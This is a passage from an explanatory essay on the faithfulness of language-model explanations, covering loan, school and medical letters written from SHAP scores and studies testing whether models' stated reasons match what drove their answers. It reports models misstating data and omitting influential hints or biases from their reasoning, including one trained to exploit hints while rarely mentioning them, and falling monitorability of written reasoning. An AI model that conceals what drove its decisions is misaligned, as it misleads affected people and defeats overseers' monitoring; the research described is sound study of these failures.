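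Sometimes the procedure gives the language model no good reason for an adverse decision. The researchers counted students as adverse cases if their predicted risk of failing was 10% or more. Because this threshold is so low, the top three features for a third of these students all pointed towards passing. A truthful letter would have said that the student's record was good but that the school assigns extra classes to anyone with a risk of 10% or more. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large instead described strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class, "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

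GPT-4o mini also misreported people's data. In explanations to some employees who had received outside job offers, it wrote that they had received few, which fitted the story of someone who didn't deserve promotion. The prompt listed this false value for comparison, as the most common one among employees with a favourable prediction.

### Who gets the wrong letters

None of the four prediction models used protected attributes such as sex, race or age. To test whether the letters treated groups differently anyway, the researchers had the language models write each letter in three conditions: with the person's true attributes in the prompt, without them, and with one of them changed, for example by presenting a woman's file as a man's.

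Accuracy differed between groups, mainly because some groups more often had the values that triggered errors. In the Saudi data, having one to five years' work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 letters, apparently because longer experience would normally look better. Of the women, 53% had this much experience, compared with 26% of the men. As a result, the letters correctly said whether the most important factor helped or hurt the employee for 37% of women and 70% of men.

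The pattern was the same for age. The language model was correct for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% of older ones. When the researchers relabelled the younger employees as older, accuracy only fell from 34% to 32%. The model was making the same mistake about everyone with the same amount of experience, whatever their age.

Another cause of differences in what the letters mentioned was a statement that gender and race had played no role in the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included it in letters to 38% of non-white law school applicants but only 12% of white ones. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white cut the figure to 10%. The statement was true, but it took up space in letters limited to 250 words. Letters with the statement mentioned 10.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for letters without it, so non-white applicants learned less about their own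 files.

GPT-4o mini mentioned health to 28% of students in poor health and 2% of the others. In nearly half of these cases, it said that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the prediction model hadn't used health.

The researchers also measured tone by counting positive and negative words:

tone = (positive words − negative words) / (positive words + negative words)

GPT-4.1 wrote slightly less positively to boys than to girls (0.37 compared with 0.44), and relabelling girls as boys lowered the positivity score to 0.36. The word list used for scoring came from research on product reviews, and nobody asked the students whether they would notice the difference.

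Hiding the protected attributes from the language model removed most of the differences in content and tone. It couldn't remove the errors about work experience, because the model's input still included how long each person had worked. With GPT-4o mini, it even lowered the share of correct values in letters to women from 95.6% to 84.2%.

Only the two most accurate models, with the attributes hidden, produced no statistically significant differences between groups. The study used 100 people per dataset and a single prompt, so it could have missed smaller differences. Still, it shows that a lender can't assume its letters are fair just because its prediction model is.

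### Correcting the letter automatically

Software that can compare a letter with the SHAP table can also send the letter back for correction. In a system built by He and Martens, one language model writes the text and another extracts its claims. When a claim doesn't match the table, the first model receives a message such as "Feature savings contains an error in value" and revises the text.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked and rewrote 100 narratives, deliberately taken from the worst of four attempts by a DeepSeek model. The number of narratives with an error fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two. Direction accuracy rose from 95.8% to 100% and rank accuracy from 90.5% to 99.0%.

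Some language models needed more detailed feedback to correct their errors. DeepSeek's newer model left 14 faulty narratives when the feedback identified only which claim was wrong, and 5 when another component supplied the relevant information from the table. Letters covering eight features were less accurate than those covering four, both before and after correction, which is a drawback for a lender whose decisions depend on many factors.

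The researchers also added a component that checked how smoothly each text read, which undid much of the improvement. In one version of the system with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 28 of the 100 narratives still had errors after two rewrites, compared with 9 without the component. To improve the flow, the component might suggest grouping similar factors, which changed their order, or reversing the direction of an effect that seemed odd. A company that judges its letters only by how well they read would therefore risk making them less accurate.

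Many of the remaining errors were mistakes by the checker. If a letter says that one factor "slightly" helped and another gave a "minor" boost, even a careful reader can't tell which mattered more. When five language models read each text and voted on its claims, the number of the best system's narratives judged faulty fell from three to one. Plain phrases such as "the second most important factor" avoid this ambiguity and probably help human readers as well.

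The results depend on the checker's accuracy, because the system stops correcting a letter once the checker approves it. He and Martens examined the letters the checker rejected but not those it approved, relying instead on earlier tests by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues in which it never approved a faulty narrative.

### Checking claims about dementia

A study of longer medical reports gives a reason to test that assumption each time. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) used a model to predict whether people with mild memory and thinking problems would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years, and language models to turn its SHAP scores into reports for doctors. Patients often haven't had all the tests the model uses, because some, such as brain scans and spinal fluid samples, are expensive or unpleasant. Kamalov therefore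 hid test results from the model and checked what the reports said about the missing results.

Such a report can help a doctor by stating whether a missing test would change the prediction. Kamalov had the hidden results, so he could restore them, rerun the prediction model and count the prediction as changed if it moved by at least ten percentage points. Without checking, 27% to 41% of the statements three small language models made about this were correct, depending on the prompt. With checking, software compared each statement with the prediction model's actual behaviour and returned false ones for up to three rounds of revision. Accuracy rose to 69% for the small models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

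The same checking barely changed the accuracy of the small models' statements about direction, from about 87% correct without it to 88% with it, because the checker rarely detected such statements. In a sample of reports, it found 120 statements about direction or rank, while a stronger language model found 8,615 about direction. In a separate set of 50 reports, annotated by a language model and confirmed by a physician, 27 had a wrong direction or a false fact about the patient, and the checker had flagged none of them.

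Extracting three or four expected features from a short letter is much easier than finding every claim in a free-form report, so this result doesn't refute He and Martens. But a company that reports "no errors found" should also report how many planted errors its checker catches. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made almost no direction errors with or without checking, so using a better model to write the letters fixed a problem that the checker couldn't.

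Kamalov also measured how faults in the attribution scores reach the reader. When a patient hasn't had a scan, the software may fill the gap with an average value, and SHAP then scores that invented value. Across five ways of handling missing tests, 12% to 23% of the total attribution went to tests the patient had never had. When all four costly tests were missing, the share rose to between 28% and 45%.

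When more of the attribution went to missing tests, the small models were more likely to cite those tests as evidence, and they more often got the direction wrong for tests that the patient did have. Some reports included the claim that a scan was unlikely to matter because its score was small, although nobody had done the scan. That claim would have passed a check against the SHAP table, but only running the model again with the real result could show whether it was true.

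### Recovering the formula from the text

Another test is whether a reader could rebuild the original from the text alone. In *Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026), one language model describes a formula in words, and a second, which sees only the description, tries to write the formula down. Software runs both formulas on 200 random inputs. If any of the results differ by more than a small tolerance, the first model writes a more detailed description. There are five levels of detail, from one sentence about the overall trend to an account of every term.

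Of 250 runs, 84% passed, most of them at the second-lowest level. The pass rate ranged from 100% for descriptions of a simple product of two quantities to 62% for the hardest set of formulas. An accurate description of a bad model can also pass. On one dataset, the formulas explained as little as 12% of the variation, but 90% of the descriptions still passed.

This test is stricter than comparing values, directions and ranks. The letter to the loan applicant would fail it, because nobody could work out from "did the most to raise your estimated risk" that each missed payment adds 0.6 to the log-odds. To pass, a text would have to convey all of the lender's weights, for instance: "Start at −3.0, add 0.5 for every ten points of debt-to-income ratio, add 0.6 for each missed payment and subtract 0.2 for each year in the job." An auditor might find that useful, but it only repeats the formula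 to the applicant in words.

Mayrhuber and colleagues tested no human readers, and their two language models were copies of the same small model, which might interpret its own phrasing more accurately than a person would. A recovery test for refusal letters could be less demanding. The second model would read the letter and predict whether the lender would approve the applicant if their debt ratio were 40%, or if they had missed no payments, and software would check the predictions against the lender's formula. A letter that led to wrong predictions would probably mislead some applicants too.

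### Fixed templates

The safest way to avoid a bad translation is to leave the language model out. A lender's staff can write the sentences once and let ordinary software fill the gaps:

"Your [feature] of [value] [raised/lowered] your estimated risk. The average applicant has [reference value]."

The software takes each factor's direction from the sign of its score, so it can describe a helpful factor as harmful only if there is a programming error, which would affect every letter and be easier to find. The letters don't include speculation about causes, and their tone is the same when the applicant is young. They can also include what narratives usually leave out, such as the reference point and how far the applicant was from the cutoff.

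A template that a language model fills in offers less protection. Kamalov tested one with fixed fields for the evidence, the missing tests and the likely effect of each. Without a template, the small models wrongly listed a test as missing in 3% of the reports on patients with complete data. With the template, they never did, apparently because they could write "none" in the field. But their direction statements were no more accurate than in free text, and only 41% of their statements about missing tests were right.

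Templates are dull and can't answer follow-up questions. Their writers also have to foresee awkward cases, such as the student whose strongest features all count in her favour. It is unclear whether readers understand templates less well than narratives, because Martens, Hinns and colleagues compared their narratives with SHAP charts, not with templates.

A template doesn't fix flaws in the SHAP scores inserted into it. A lender could instead fill the template with counterfactuals and check each one on its model before sending the letter.

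## Whether a language model's own stated reasons can be trusted

Anyone can check a letter written from a SHAP table against the table, but there is no such record to check when a language model explains its own decision. The model's stated reasons may have had nothing to do with its answer, even though they come in fluent clinical, legal or financial prose that most readers can follow.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model and gives it the refused applicant's file. The model answers "Refuse" and adds that a debt-to-income ratio of 45% is too high for someone with one year in her job. Both facts are in the file, and a loan officer might have written the same explanation. But it would be just as plausible if the model had refused her because of her two missed payments.

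### How a model can explain without looking back

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It turns the text so far into numbers, passes them through many layers of weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next word. Software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of predicting words from their context back to the earliest language models.

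When a language model assessing a loan application has written "Refuse, because", it calculates which words are likely to follow. It learned to do this partly from people's explanations of refusals, which often mention debt. Nothing in this process requires the model to identify which parts of the application raised the probability of "Refuse". Some intermediate results of the calculation that produced "Refuse" remain available while the model writes its explanation, so an accurate explanation is possible, but the model can produce a plausible one just by knowing how people explain refusals. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) points out that the answer and the explanation may not depend on the same weights.

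A model can also write its reasoning before its answer, a technique called chain-of-thought. The model then predicts its answer from text that includes these steps, so they can affect the answer. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long workings first, rely on this. But the text also includes the applicant's file, and the model may get its answer directly from the file, regardless of the written steps.

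### Changing what the reasons leave out

The simplest test is to change something that the stated reasons don't mention. Because a language model's answers can vary, the lender could run the applicant's file through the model 50 times, then delete the missed payments and run it 50 more times. If refusals fell from 45 to 10 while the explanations mentioned only debt and time in the job, the explanations would have left out a decisive factor.

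A well-known 2023 test by Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that suggesting an answer in the question could change a model's answer without the suggestion appearing in its reasoning. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives a hiring example with GPT-3.5, an old model. Asked 100 times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified as a nurse, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never sex.

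Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tests whether two reasoning models acknowledge the hints they use. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

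In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded a model during training for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. It learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings its reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Anthropic cautions that the questions may have been too easy to require written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might have to write down what it used.

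Later results vary widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary working but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but final answers may also omit it because they are shorter. A patient or loan applicant who sees only the final answer would usually not see the hint acknowledged.

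The percentages also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning models explain themselves more faithfully than other models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned influential cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models did. But progress isn't guaranteed. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

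### Wrong hints in medical questions

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a hint test on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B".

| | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong answer in the hint | Correct with the wrong hint | Explanation mentioned the hint |
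|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | 27% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 17% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | 15% | Almost never |

Patient records sometimes contain mistaken diagnoses by a doctor's colleagues. If a model repeats one and supports it with symptoms from the record, the doctor could mistake its answer for an independent second opinion. By contrast, nobody writes "the correct answer is option B" in a patient's record, and a model trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat that line as an instruction.

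Turpin and colleagues had found that patterns in the answers to practice examples influenced earlier models. This weakness had almost disappeared in the newer models, which wrongly chose option B on the next question in at most 2% of cases when B was the correct answer to every practice example.

A paper cited in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. The steps the model writes down may indeed have contributed to its answer, even if something else did too. But such an incomplete explanation is still a problem for a reader who needs to know the decisive factor.

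### A patient who collapsed at practice

Matton and colleagues compare what a model's explanation mentions with what affects its answer. In one of their cases, a 19-year-old woman collapses during cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, but is alert and oriented when she reaches the hospital. She insists that she is fat and refuses fluids and meals. The model must choose the best long-term treatment from four options, including cognitive-behavioural therapy and psychiatric care in hospital.

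A second language model lists the facts in the case, then rewrites the case with one fact removed at a time. The model under test answers each version 50 times. The effect of a fact is

effect = Σ new share × ln(new share / original share)

where the sum runs over the possible answers, and the shares are how often the model chooses each one. Suppose it originally chooses therapy 90% of the time and hospital care 10%. If removing a fact changes the shares to 60% and 40%, the effect is about 0.31. If they change to 77% and 23%, it is about 0.07.

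The researchers then count how often the explanations present each fact as a reason. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three of the facts gave these results:

| | Effect on the answer | Cited in explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The patient's mental state affected the recommendation more than any other fact in the case, but no explanation mentioned it. A doctor might not mention it either, because being alert is normal and people tend to explain decisions by what is unusual. But if the record was wrong and the patient had arrived confused, a doctor who read only the explanation wouldn't realise that correcting this entry could change the recommendation.

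The faithfulness score is the correlation between effects and citations, so 1 would be a perfect match. Across 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These estimates are rough, with a plausible range for Claude of 0.01 to 0.59, and all three models are now old.

Explanations can also omit an influence that developers probably intended. In another test, Matton and colleagues asked language models which of two volunteers, a rich man or a low-income man, was "generally incompetent". The GPT models usually declined to choose, saying the evidence was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's incomes, the models often chose the man who had asked for help, although the evidence about the men's actions was no clearer. The researchers attribute the difference to safety training that discourages answers about social groups, but the models' explanations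 never mentioned this influence.

### Altering the reasoning or its evidence

Another test changes the model's written reasoning but not the question. Tamera Lanham and colleagues proposed several versions in 2023, including cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake and replacing the text with dots. Suppose a model writes that a child weighs 20 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, so the dose is 300 mg. A researcher changes 300 mg to 400 mg and asks for the final answer. If the model answers 400 mg, it used that line, but if it still answers 300 mg, the line may not have affected its answer.

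But the model might have worked out the dose again from the question, which is what a hospital would want. Parcalabescu and Frank object that when a model could have answered without its reasoning, the test can't show whether it relies on that reasoning or on the question.

Afolabi and colleagues required models to quote, in each step of an explanation, the words in the question that the step relied on. They then deleted the quoted words from the question, one quotation at a time, and asked it again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. They take this as a sign that the models often made up their reasons after choosing an answer.

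That conclusion is too strong, because these deletions share a weakness with the comprehensiveness test. If a fever, a stiff neck and cloudy spinal fluid all point to meningitis, removing any one of them may leave the diagnosis unchanged even if the model used all three. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

They also report that deletions improved answers more often than harmed them. This claim compares the share of deletions that corrected a wrong answer with the share that spoiled a right one. ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

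Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models, most of them openly available, by removing medical concepts the models had cited in their explanations from 150 exam questions. The models' answers changed 23.3% of the time, less often when the original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). The paper calls this a paradox. A simpler explanation is that models are less sure of their wrong answers, so almost any change to the question can alter them. It is also unclear what the researchers removed, because the paper's example counts "DiGeorge syndrome" as a cited concept, although this is the model's diagnosis and doesn't appear in the case description.

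### Comparing two sets of scores

Parcalabescu and Frank developed CC-SHAP to avoid editing the question. It uses SHAP to calculate how much each input word contributed to the answer. It then does the same for each word of the explanation and combines those results into one set of scores. It compares the two sets as proportions, giving a value from −1 to +1. A high value means the answer and the explanation drew on the input in similar ways.

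Suppose a model diagnoses malaria, and the patient's recent travel accounts for 60% of the contributions to that answer, her fever for 30% and her age for 10%. If travel accounts for only 10% of the contributions to the explanation, fever for 70% and age for 20%, the score is low because the two sets of contributions differ. For a note of 100 words, the software estimates the scores from 201 combinations of words.

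CC-SHAP doesn't need anyone to judge whether an explanation mentions a particular fact, but it can't detect what the explanation says about that fact. An explanation that stated "her recent travel is irrelevant" might draw heavily on the words about travel and get a high score. The method also needs the model's word probabilities, which companies don't always provide, and, like SHAP, it requires a difficult choice about what should replace a missing input.

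CC-SHAP's developers say that it and the earlier tests measure only self-consistency, because none of them examines how the model's internal calculations lead to its answer. An unfaithful explanation can therefore pass these tests, as a faithful one should. When the developers ran the tests on 11 models and five tasks, different tests gave widely different results for the same models and data. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, also found that two faithfulness measures could disagree substantially. A company could therefore make its model look more faithful by choosing the test with the most favorable result.

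Companies often compress models by storing their weights less precisely, so that they run on cheaper computers, but this can make the models' explanations less faithful. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, used a hint test and CC-SHAP on six models, with data that included health claims. Compression lowered faithfulness by up to 3.9%, which is a modest loss, but a hospital that runs a compressed model should test that version.

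### Tying the reasons to the calculation

One way to get more faithful reasons is to have the model write them from evidence about how it computed its answer. In an attribution-guided explanation, software first scores how much each part of the file affected the answer, and the model must then explain its decision using the highest-scoring parts. This could stop the loan explanation from omitting the missed payments. But the model can still misreport the scores, as in narratives written from SHAP tables, or invent a reason why a high-scoring word mattered.

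Qing Lyu and colleagues proposed a method that computes the answer from the model's stated reasoning. The language model translates the question into a short computer program, which ordinary software then runs. If the lender's model wrote out the loan formula with the applicant's values, anyone could check that those lines led to the refusal, but they couldn't check in the same way why the model wrote them. Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, which would include deciding whether a rehabilitation clinic counts as a hospital.

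Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the tool measures how much a pattern of internal activity affects what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts. This identifies concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", even if it never writes them down. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place these patterns in a band of the model's middle layers.

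The patterns also affect what the model can do. *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, an online summary of the work, gives the example of "France". Once that concept is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked such patterns, the model still held normal conversations but lost its more complex abilities.

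An auditor using this tool might see that the concept "woman" was active while a model assessed a loan, even though the model's explanation mentioned only debt. That would give her a reason to change the applicant's sex and run the file again. She would still need the second run, because the tool averages over many contexts and doesn't show what influenced one decision. If she didn't find the concept, the model might still have used the applicant's sex, because most of what a language model does bypasses these patterns.

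A tool that detects false explanations from a model's internal activity is still some way from being ready for clinics, courts or banks. A hospital that rents a commercial model over the internet usually can't inspect that activity. Researchers would also have to test the tool on real patient records or loan files to measure how many false explanations it catches and how many sound ones it wrongly flags.

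### Checking reasons whatever their origin

People can check many stated reasons without knowing how the model produced them. A loan officer can compare a debt ratio with bank statements, a judge can look up a precedent, and a doctor can consult a treatment guideline. If the facts are right and the rule supports the decision, the reasons may justify it, and some philosophers prefer this kind of justification to an explanation of the model.

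Such checks can catch serious errors. In an example from Anthropic, a model is asked what increases cancer risk and given a hint that points to a wrong answer, fish. The model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint. A doctor could reject the argument without knowing about the hint, but a patient might accept it. Afolabi and colleagues had people rate three models' answers to 30 real patients' questions. Five doctors saw clear differences between the models, while ten laypeople rated them all about equally well.

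Checking a model's stated reasons fails when the facts could support more than one decision. In the nursing example, someone could defend choosing either candidate, and every fact in the explanations might be correct. In one explanation, the model chose the younger woman for her problem-solving skills. In another, after the swap, it favoured the older woman because her age suggested experience. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect that sex had influenced the choice.

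*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also argues that medical checklists verify what a model states but not why it states it. Finding out why requires changing the input or the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

How much it matters that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones depends on how people use them. A doctor can treat them as suggestions, check them against the patient's record and make her own decision. An official can do the same with a benefit claim, provided she examines the file herself. A US lender that lets the model decide has less freedom. If missed payments caused a refusal, Regulation B doesn't allow the lender to cite only the applicant's debt in its letter, even if the debt would have justified the refusal.
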